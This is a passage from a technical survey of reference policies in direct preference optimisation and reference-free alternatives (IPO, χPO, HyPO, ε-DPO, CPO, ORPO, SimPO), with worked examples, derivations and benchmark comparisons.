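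The weight DPO's gradient gives a pair can shrink while the policy still favours the worse response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1, where Δ is the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser. Probabilities that fit these numbers are 0.02 for the winner and 0.40 for the loser under the reference, and 0.11 and 0.30 under the policy. The winner has become 5.5 times as likely and the loser a quarter less likely, so the implicit reward, β times the log ratio of policy to reference, is higher for the winner by 2. The weight on the pair has therefore dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the model still produces the loser nearly three times as often as the winner.

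As with responses B and C in the first section, this policy is correct under the KL-regularised objective if people choose the winner 88% of the time. Whether the reference's margin is worth keeping depends on where it came from. A good model may give the loser more probability because the annotator made a mistake, or merely because the loser is shorter, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

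### How strong the constraint should be

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how much the reference matters. They started from two supervised fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different language models. GPT-4 scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the winner, and one chosen at random from the other three became the loser. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

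They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 804 prompts against GPT-4's own answers. The score is the model's win percentage, adjusted for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. The table also shows how often the Mistral model ranked unseen UltraFeedback pairs correctly, by its implicit reward and by its plain probabilities.

| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward | Mistral pairs ranked correctly by probability |
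|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The original DPO versions of these two models used β = 0.1. Both models did better with a smaller β, which weakens the constraint, but performance fell quickly when β was too small. Halving β from its best value lowered Tulu's score by 2.6 points, leaving it worse than before DPO, and halving it again made the model degenerate. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 4.82 before training, reached its best score of 5.89 at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001. With 804 prompts, chance can move a score of 16 by about a point, so these results locate the best β only roughly. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the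 test, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4 more directly than agreement with people.

The last two columns show that the disagreement in the worked example is common. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranks 72% of the pairs correctly, but the policy's own probabilities do no better than chance. The gradient weight suggests why a smaller β narrows the gap between the two. At β = 0.1, the weight on a pair falls to 0.12 once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 20 nats. At β = 0.01, that takes 200 nats, so training keeps adjusting the policy on pairs that the reference ranked badly. Better ranking did not always bring a higher AlpacaEval score. The Mistral model ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, where its score was the lowest of the five trained versions.

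### What happens to individual tokens

Liu and colleagues also compared the log probabilities that the trained and reference models gave to each token in the validation data, and averaged the differences for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. DPO lowered most of these probabilities a little, but a few had an average difference of −10, which makes those tokens about 22,000 times less likely. Smaller values of β produced more of these extremes.

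The common token whose probability fell most was the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its response. A model that rarely produces it writes longer answers, as the models trained with a smaller β did. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole sequences doesn't prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of single tokens.

This is unsurprising because Δ_θ is a difference between two sums over tokens, and both responses normally end with an end-of-sequence token. If training lowers that token's log probability by 10 in both responses, the changes cancel and the loss stays the same. A penalty on sampled text would increase. Suppose the reference would end a response at some point with 90% probability and the policy almost always continues. The log ratio at that token is then about log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, and a similar penalty is added at every later point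 where the reference would probably have stopped.

### Removing the reference, or using a stronger one

To test whether DPO needs a reference, Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model with Δ_ref removed from the loss. This is equivalent to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, as with the uniform reference described earlier. The best score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and the average answer grew from 205 tokens before training to 745, compared with 359 for DPO. The model trained without a reference had more extreme end-of-sequence probabilities, but they differed less between good and bad responses, so it had learned less about when to stop.

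Its best β was 100, ten thousand times the best value for DPO. At β = 100, the weight on a pair is close to zero once the winner's log probability is 0.1 higher than the loser's. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by this margin therefore have little further effect on training, which is a crude substitute for the constraint that the reference provided.

They also tried using the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference. The log ratio then measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. This scored 13.63 with answers averaging 389 tokens, so even a poor reference kept the length under control. ORPO, a reference-free method with a different regulariser, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. That beats the published DPO model trained at β = 0.1, which scored 13.42, but not the DPO model with a tuned β. A comparison between DPO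 and a reference-free method can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned DPO.

Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which themselves score 20.55 and 34.40. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

| Reference | Score when training Mistral-7B | Score when training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own SFT version | 16.25 | 10.46 |
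| Mistral-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Mistral-7B did worse with the stronger of the two references. With Mistral-v0.2 as its reference, Tulu ended below its starting score of 8.50, and it degenerated whenever β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained. Mistral-7B and Mistral-v0.2 share a base model, while Tulu belongs to the Llama family. The resemblance doesn't have to extend to the vocabulary, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 tokenize text differently.

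This explanation rests on four combinations, and Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance. The clear success, Mistral-7B with Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, came at β = 1, a hundred times the best value with its own SFT model. Such a large β keeps the policy's margins close to the reference's, so the model may have improved largely by imitating a stronger related model, which it did not outperform. In a further test, the researchers used the best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference for a new run from the SFT model. The new model scored 16.75, against 16.24 for the reference, a difference too small to show that repeating the procedure helps.

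### When the constraint vanishes

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a large β may not keep the policy near the reference in DPO. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward. The difference is still infinite after dividing by β, so the optimal policy gives y_l a probability of zero regardless of β.

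Preferences are rarely unanimous, but they often look unanimous in a dataset. Suppose that 80% of people would choose y_w. With many labels for this pair, the DPO loss has a minimum where β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) = log 4, which is a margin of 14 nats over the reference at β = 0.1. With a single label, the observed preference is 100% and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Even five annotators would all choose y_w about a third of the time. When the labels are unanimous, β affects how quickly the policy moves away from the reference but not where it ends up.

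RLHF has some protection because it trains a reward model first. The best fit to the same data would also require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model and in practice it underfits, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can counteract them. DPO loses this accidental safeguard because it has no separate reward model, though early stopping can partly replace it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that a response beats a random alternative. This lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The resulting loss is

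( Δ_θ − Δ_ref − 1/(2β) )²

where their symbol for β is τ. The policy's margin now has a finite target, 1/(2β) above the reference's: 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. If the policy overshoots, the gradient changes sign and pulls it back, which never happens with a single pair in DPO. With two responses, a uniform reference and a preference that always goes the same way, DPO gives the winner a probability of 1 at every β. IPO gives it 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. In simulations with three responses and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO put nearly all the probability on the top response at every β they tried, and IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large.

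The fixed target also means that a policy can fit the IPO loss perfectly and still rank a pair wrongly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. This happens when the reference's log-probability margin in favour of the loser exceeds 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, this means the reference makes the loser more than 148 times as likely as the winner, which is a small ratio for responses of several hundred tokens.

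IPO also fails to control the probabilities of responses outside the pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the loss limits the ratio between two responses without keeping either near its reference probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the loss leaves the probability of a response missing from the data almost undetermined. DPO has the same weakness, as the y₃ example in the first section showed, and bounding the reward doesn't fix it.

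IPO's theoretical advantage also didn't carry over to chatbots in the results that Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored 20.3 with a Mistral model and 35.6 with a Llama 3 model, against 26.8 and 40.3 for DPO. On MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO, with 7.8 against 7.6 for Mistral and 8.3 against 8.0 for Llama 3. The vanishing constraint is mathematically real, but it doesn't appear to be what limits DPO most in runs of ordinary length.

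### A penalty that measures coverage

IPO changes the reward and keeps the KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the divergence itself is too weak. Their argument concerns how well a reward learned from the reference's responses carries over to the policy's responses, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

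The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, and C averages the ratio itself. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a C of 100. With a reference probability of 0.0001, the divergence only doubles to 9.2 nats, but C rises to 10,000.

C is the more relevant number because, as in the earlier bound on reward-model error, the error can grow by a factor of at most about √C. Guaranteeing a given accuracy therefore requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to C. Data requirements rise exponentially with the KL divergence, while the penalty rises only linearly. An adequate penalty would penalise C directly. Apart from constants, C is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

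χ²-Preference Optimisation (χPO) modifies the DPO loss by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clipping the resulting reward difference to a fixed range. The added z term comes from the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, where the algebra behind DPO no longer holds.

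The new term matters mostly when a response becomes more likely. Suppose β = 0.1, the required reward gap is 2, and the loser's probability stays at its reference value. The winner then has to become e²⁰, or 485 million, times as likely as under the reference in DPO, but only about 18 times as likely in χPO.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The reference gives a probability of 0.5 to a safe response with a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.05 each. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the data, so the learned reward may confuse them. A fourth response takes the remaining 0.4 and has a reward of 0. Their formulas give the following policies at β = 0.1 if the learned reward does confuse the two:

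| | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

DPO also reduces the probability of the safe response from 0.50 to 0.06, even though the safe response wins its comparisons with the fourth response, the only other one in the data. This may help explain why DPO is often observed to lower the probability of winners as well as losers. A larger β would protect DPO in this small case, but it would also make the policy respond weakly to correct rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, no choice of β lets DPO match χPO on problems of this kind. They also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a popular remedy, fails on the same example.

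Huang and colleagues' general guarantee is that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends χPO to private and noisy preference data, relies on the same contrast. χPO's guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer an equivalent guarantee for general preferences, which may be cyclic.

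In experiments on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o compared summaries from χPO and DPO with a baseline. At β = 0.05, a standard setting, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons after one epoch and DPO won 55.8%, no real difference. After four epochs, their win rates fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO stayed above 50% throughout, whereas DPO won 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four. χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β or excessive training, but its best result was hardly better than DPO's. Some of this robustness may come from χPO constraining the policy more than DPO does at the same β.

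*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) later compared the methods on a problem with three responses. χPO beat DPO when the reference was the distribution that had generated the data. When that distribution was unknown, so that the reference could not match it, both methods failed, though in different ways. This limitation follows from the coverage argument, because C measures distance from the reference and describes the data only if the reference generated them. Other language models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so an SFT reference doesn't meet that condition there.

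### References that favour the rejected answer

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worry that DPO never stops widening the margin between the two responses in a pair, while Yuan and colleagues worry that it slows down too soon. Both can be right, because the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks early but never reaches zero. Yuan and colleagues call the early slowdown, shown in the example at the start of this section, "premature satisfaction". It affects pairs with a negative Δ_ref, where they call the reference "pessimistic".

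A better reference only partly reduces the problem. Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref on UltraFeedback for three 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3: the base model, the SFT model and a model already trained on preferences with SimPO, a reference-free method. Better models were pessimistic less often, but even the SimPO-trained model was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref in the loss with max{0, Δ_ref}. This changes the loss only when the reference favours the loser. HyPO then treats the reference as neutral, so the weight depends only on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the example, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73.

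With the same starting model and training settings, HyPO increased the share of evaluation pairs that the policy's probabilities ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. Training took about as long as with DPO. In the main experiments, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 24.3 to 34.7 for a Llama 3 model that started from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and from 35.1 to 38.9 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model. HyPO also beat DPO with a 12-billion-parameter model, with a Qwen model, and on a different preference dataset.

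The main experiments included two other changes, however. The reference was a SimPO-trained model, and the loss required the policy to beat the clipped reference margin by an extra 10 nats. Ablations on the two Llama 3 models separate these effects. Averaged over both models and over raw and length-adjusted scores, DPO reached 32.1, clipping alone 36.8 and the full version of HyPO 41.0, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain. SimPO averaged 36.5, so clipping alone clearly improves on DPO but only equals a good reference-free method. The full version needs a reference model that has already had a round of preference training.

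HyPO also loses some of what a reference preserves. Suppose the reference makes response A 20 times as likely as response B, a margin of 3 nats, and people are evenly split between them. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 3, so the policy keeps the reference's proportions. HyPO compares the policy's margin for the winner with 3 when A wins and with 0 when B wins, so its loss is lowest halfway between, at 1.5. A ends up only 4.5 times as likely as B, although people have no overall preference. If A is grammatical and B is not, and the annotators were judging something else, this change makes the policy worse. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that when a label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO trains the policy towards the error more strongly than DPO would. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they found no extra loss of ability.

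### A separate β for each pair

HyPO adjusts the reference's margin and leaves β alone. ε-DPO, by Lee and colleagues, keeps the reference's margin and adjusts β for each pair, choosing among the current β, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small number.

Training a separate model for every value of β would take far too much computation, so the method estimates the effect of changing β from outputs that DPO computes anyway. A policy trained with a slightly smaller β would have moved a little further from the reference. To imitate it, the method increases the difference between the current model's score for each possible next token and the reference's score by a fraction ε. To imitate a larger β, it shrinks the difference by the same fraction. A preference pair gets the smaller β if the preferred response's margin over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, and the larger β if the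 margin grows steadily as β rises. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

With a Llama 3 model, ε-DPO scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 40.3. With a Mistral model, the scores were 35.6 and 26.8. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, ε-DPO's gain over DPO was 4.1 points for Llama 3 but only 0.9 for Mistral. With Llama 3, ε-DPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than methods that update the reference during training, which scored 42.8 and 43.5. In a separate experiment on conversations with human labels, those methods needed a larger KL divergence than ε-DPO to achieve a similar win rate.

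It is less clear which pairs should have a larger β. An earlier method, β-DPO, raises β when the implicit reward already separates the responses by a wide margin, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from such pairs. ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs that are hard for the model to separate, which makes the model learn more from them because β also multiplies the gradient. The two approaches are nearly opposite, yet both scored higher than DPO with a fixed β. Lee and colleagues argue that a wide implicit margin is an unreliable sign of a good pair. Their higher scores give this some support, although the β-DPO result, 43.4 with Llama 3, comes from a different team's training run.

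## Training language models without a reference policy

HyPO and ε-DPO adjust how the reference affects each pair. CPO, ORPO and SimPO remove it from the loss, even though a good SFT model is available to serve as the reference. They were designed to save memory and training time, and to train the probabilities the model uses to generate text rather than their ratio to a reference. The memory argument is the weakest, because DPO can compute Δ_ref before training and then doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory.

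### What takes the reference's place

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) comes from machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), scoring models grade three translations of each sentence. The best becomes the winner, the worst becomes the loser, and training ignores the third. The loss for a pair is

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

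The first term is the DPO loss with a uniform reference. With this term alone, the probabilities of both the winner and the loser could fall, as long as the loser's fell faster. The second term counters this by rewarding the policy for giving the winner a high probability. It comes from a behaviour-cloning regulariser that keeps the policy near the distribution of preferred translations.

Apart from a constant, this regulariser is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over the preferred data instead of the policy's own output, so it only weakly penalises a policy for producing responses that are very unlikely in that data. Suppose a policy matches the preferred-data distribution, except that it moves a tenth of its probability to a response that had a probability of one in a billion. The likelihood term rises by only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, whereas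 the KL divergence in RLHF would be 1.7 nats with the preferred-data distribution as the reference. CPO is still used for translation, for example in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, drop the separate SFT stage as well as the reference. They first fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, and found that the rejected responses became more probable too. Imitation teaches a model the general style of an answer, which good and bad answers share. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) therefore imitates the winner and adds a mild penalty on the loser:

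L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ log σ( log( p_w / (1 − p_w) ) − log( p_l / (1 − p_l) ) )

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the two responses. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that ORPO therefore also corrects for length. If p_w is 0.5 and p_l is 0.4, the imitation term is 0.69 and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral, which would reduce the preference term in this example to 0.05.

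Hong and colleagues' Mistral model, trained with ORPO, scored 11.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr-β, a Mistral model trained by other developers with SFT and then DPO, scored 11.0. The standard errors are about 1, so this is a tie, but ORPO used one fewer training stage. ORPO's larger wins over DPO in Hong and colleagues' runs are less convincing because their DPO baselines were weak, and their DPO version of Llama 2 produced output that they could not evaluate.

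Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from the mismatch between training and use. After DPO, only about half of their training pairs had a winner with the higher average log probability per token. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) trains that average directly:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed margin.

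SimPO divides a response's log probability by its length, which partly replaces the baseline that a reference policy provides. Suppose a 300-token winner has a total log probability of −240 and a 100-token loser has −100. The loser's total is 140 nats higher, largely because it is shorter, but the winner has the higher average per token, at −0.8 compared with −1.0. A loss based on totals would inflate the probability of long responses to compensate, and Meng and colleagues found that removing the normalisation led to longer, worse answers. An SFT reference also corrects for length, since its own totals fall as responses get longer. Unlike SimPO, it also corrects for rare names and technical terms, which lower a response's average under almost any model.

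Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half when the winner's average log probability is 0.4 above the loser's, which means the winner's typical token is 1.5 times as probable as the loser's. The weight keeps falling as this gap widens but never reaches zero, so the margin, unlike IPO's target, doesn't stop the policy from moving further.

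The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the policy near the SFT model it starts from, but Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from that model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the ability of large models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew.

### Deriving SimPO from maximum-entropy learning

DPO follows from the KL-regularised objective, and Meng and colleagues gave no comparable derivation for SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply most of one. They start from expected reward plus an entropy bonus, E[r(x, y)] + αH(π). Since this is the KL-regularised objective with a uniform reference, its solution is

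π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x, y)/α)

Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z, as in DPO, and leaves the loss

−log σ( α log π_θ(y_w|x) − α log π_θ(y_l|x) )

This objective is CPO without its likelihood term. Çağatan and Akgün get SimPO from it by dividing α by the length of each response and subtracting γ. They describe both steps as practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

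A small change to the objective almost yields the first addition. Suppose the policy maximises E[r(x, y) − (α/|y|) log π(y|x)], an entropy bonus in which each response's log probability is divided by its length. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x, y) = (α/|y|) ( log π(y|x) + 1 ) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels. The difference in reward is then SimPO's difference in average log probability plus α(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). With α = 2.5 and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the extra term is only 0.0125. SimPO without its margin is therefore very nearly the offline counterpart of a length-normalised entropy bonus.

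SimPO's margin γ has no such origin. A Bradley-Terry model can give one side a fixed advantage, such as playing at home, but that side has to be chosen before the result is known. SimPO subtracts the margin from the reward of whichever response won. With γ = 1, two equally good responses would each have a 27% chance of winning, so their chances would add up to 54% instead of 100%. The margin also exaggerates preferences. If 80% of people choose one response, the best fit is a reward gap of 1.39 without a margin and 2.15 with γ = 1. Without a margin, a gap of 2.15 would correspond to a 90% preference.

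The SimPO loss has γ where the DPO loss has βΔ_ref. SimPO therefore acts like DPO with an imaginary reference that favours the winner of every pair by the same amount per token. Real SFT models favour the loser in about half of pairs. On those pairs, DPO requires less separation than it would with a neutral reference, while SimPO requires more on every pair.

### The same objective online

If a reference-free objective works on fixed pairs, it might also replace the KL penalty when the policy generates its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each policy wrote summaries of up to 53 tokens and a learned reward model scored them. RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no critic, then updated the policy. The reward took one of two forms:

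KL penalty: r_φ(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )
entropy bonus: r_φ(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

The entropy bonus is divided by length because a policy could otherwise increase it by writing longer outputs. Çağatan and Akgün used β = 0.05 for the KL penalty and six values from 0.01 to 0.5 for the entropy bonus. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against the human-written ones in the dataset.

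| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable |

At the learning rate where the KL runs were stable, the entropy runs overoptimised at every model size. Lowering the rate tenfold prevented this for the 1B and 6.9B models. The 1B model then beat its SFT version, but it did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the improvement came from the smaller steps. The 2.8B model overoptimised with all six coefficients and never beat its SFT version, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

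The entropy bonus shrank during the stable 1B runs and grew during the overoptimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy. It stayed bounded in the KL runs, even those that overoptimised because β was too small, but kept growing in the entropy runs despite their much lower learning rates.

Clipping limits how much one update may change an action's probability, normally to about 20%. Çağatan and Akgün cut the limit to 0.01% for the 2.8B model, but the changes between versions still grew and the model eventually overoptimised. Small changes can add up if they are in the same direction. A thousand such changes of 0.01% would change a token's log probability by 0.1 and that of a 50-token summary by 5 nats.

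A further experiment reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training penalised randomness, to test whether any added reward term would cause the same trouble. At 1B and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training, and 0.05 achieved a win rate competitive with the KL penalty's. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and 0.2 or more stalled learning. At 2.8B no coefficient worked. Small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones led to overoptimisation, the opposite of the pattern at 1B. The 1B result is good evidence that the sign of the entropy term matters. The reversal at 2.8B is hard to explain and suggests that something else was also wrong at that size.

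Each configuration had only one run. The 2.8B failure is too consistent to be bad luck in a single run, but chance could explain why only the middle-sized model fails at the lower rate. The experiments cover one task and one family of rather old models. Çağatan and Akgün tried to add a dialogue dataset but could not get a working DPO baseline on it.

The two reward terms also differ greatly in strength, because only the entropy term is divided by length. For a 50-token summary and β = 0.05, a change of one nat in the summary's log probability moves the KL reward by 0.05 and the entropy reward by 0.001. With the largest entropy coefficient, the entropy reward still moves by only 0.01. The experiments therefore compare a substantial penalty with a weak bonus. They show clearly that this bonus cannot replace the penalty, but are less conclusive about how much damage the bonus itself does.

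### Why an entropy bonus does not pull the policy back

Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by how each term responds to drift. As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy term has no such restoring force, because it adds reward whenever the policy gives its own response a lower probability. Splitting the KL penalty into two parts makes this precise:

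−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E_π[ log π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that rewards text to which the reference policy assigns high probability. A reference-free method drops the second term.

Suppose that in ordinary text the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.4. Before multiplying by β, the entropy term adds 0.69 to the reward and the KL term subtracts 0.22. Now suppose the policy drifts towards gibberish, where it gives a typical token a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.00001. The entropy term now adds 2.3 and the KL term subtracts 9.2. An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, nearly all of which are meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues' earlier run with an entropy bonus produced varied gibberish, which is consistent with this.

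However, this account cannot explain every failure. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so completely random text receives a length-normalised bonus of about β log 50,000, or 10.8β. The bonus is 5.4 units of reward at the largest coefficient but only 0.11 at the smallest, which is unlikely to have ruined the 2.8B model. At the smallest coefficients, the likelier cause is that nothing restrained the policy from exploiting the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün call the evidence for their mechanism correlational.

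### Why fixed data hide the problem

SimPO works with nearly the same objective because it never scores text that the policy generates. Its loss compares two responses from a dataset, both usually fluent, so the policy is not rewarded for drifting towards gibberish. In online training, by contrast, the policy receives the entropy bonus for its own samples, and any flaw in the reward model that those samples exploit affects the next update.

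This protection comes from the data and from short training. With enough comparisons covering every possible response, SimPO without its margin would produce almost the same policy as the online entropy objective. But real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, and developers usually stop after one pass.

Offline training can also go wrong when the steps are too large. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on the summarisation pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to suit DPO. The model overoptimised at every margin from 0 to 2, drastically lowering the probabilities of the responses in the data, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well and a suitable margin helped. A low learning rate does not fully explain SimPO's success, since one published SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO.

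Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training the reference mainly supplies a bounded margin, which a constant can approximate. They base this on training a 1B model with DPO, during which Δ_ref stayed within a narrow range. But they plotted averages over batches, which hide the differences between pairs that a constant margin cannot reproduce. They also doubt that a reference is enough to prevent offline overoptimisation, and report that they could not reproduce the results of χPO, which strengthens DPO's penalty.

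### Chat benchmarks

Three groups have compared SimPO with DPO on similar models, all trained on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, tuned every method's settings, and Yuan and colleagues ran a small search over settings for each method they reproduced.

| Starting model | DPO / SimPO, Meng and colleagues | DPO / SimPO, Jang and colleagues | DPO / SimPO, Yuan and colleagues |
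|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary SFT | 15.1 / 21.5 | 15.1 / 21.8 | 22.6 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8 / 32.1 | 25.4 / 32.8 | 35.1 / 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3 / 44.7 | 39.0 / 43.5 | 40.9 / 46.0 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3 to 7 points in every comparison, so its advantage is real in this setting. But for the two Mistral models, that advantage is smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest DPO scores that the groups report. Yuan and colleagues' DPO versions of these models beat both of the other groups' SimPO versions. Because the groups share a benchmark, a GPT-4 judge and a source of prompts, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO had a higher length-adjusted score than DPO (52.1 to 50.4), but scored lower than DPO without the adjustment and on Arena-Hard.

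Dropping the reference does not explain SimPO's lead. CPO and ORPO also drop it, yet neither beat DPO's length-adjusted score in any of the four combinations of model and data that Jang and colleagues tested. On one Llama 3 dataset, CPO scored 28.1, ORPO 27.0 and DPO 39.0. SimPO's treatment of length and its margin seem to matter more than the missing reference, although its loss also lacks the imitation term that CPO and ORPO have, which could account for some of the difference.

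The margin, γ, makes SimPO slow to tune. On 16 A100 processors, Jang and colleagues measured 1.5 hours for one SimPO run and 2 hours for one DPO run. But they searched 18 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, for totals of 27 hours and 6 hours. A smaller search would narrow this difference but could miss a good value of γ, which greatly affected SimPO's score.

IRPO replaces SimPO's fixed margin, γ, with one estimated for each pair. Its loss is derived from a KL penalty towards the unknown policy that wrote the winning responses. A classifier trained to tell winning responses from losing ones estimates the probability ratios that the loss needs. Having no γ to tune reduces the hyperparameter search, but the length-normalised version of IRPO beat SimPO in only one of the four settings, by 52.3 to 50.7, and trailed by 2 to 5 points in the others.

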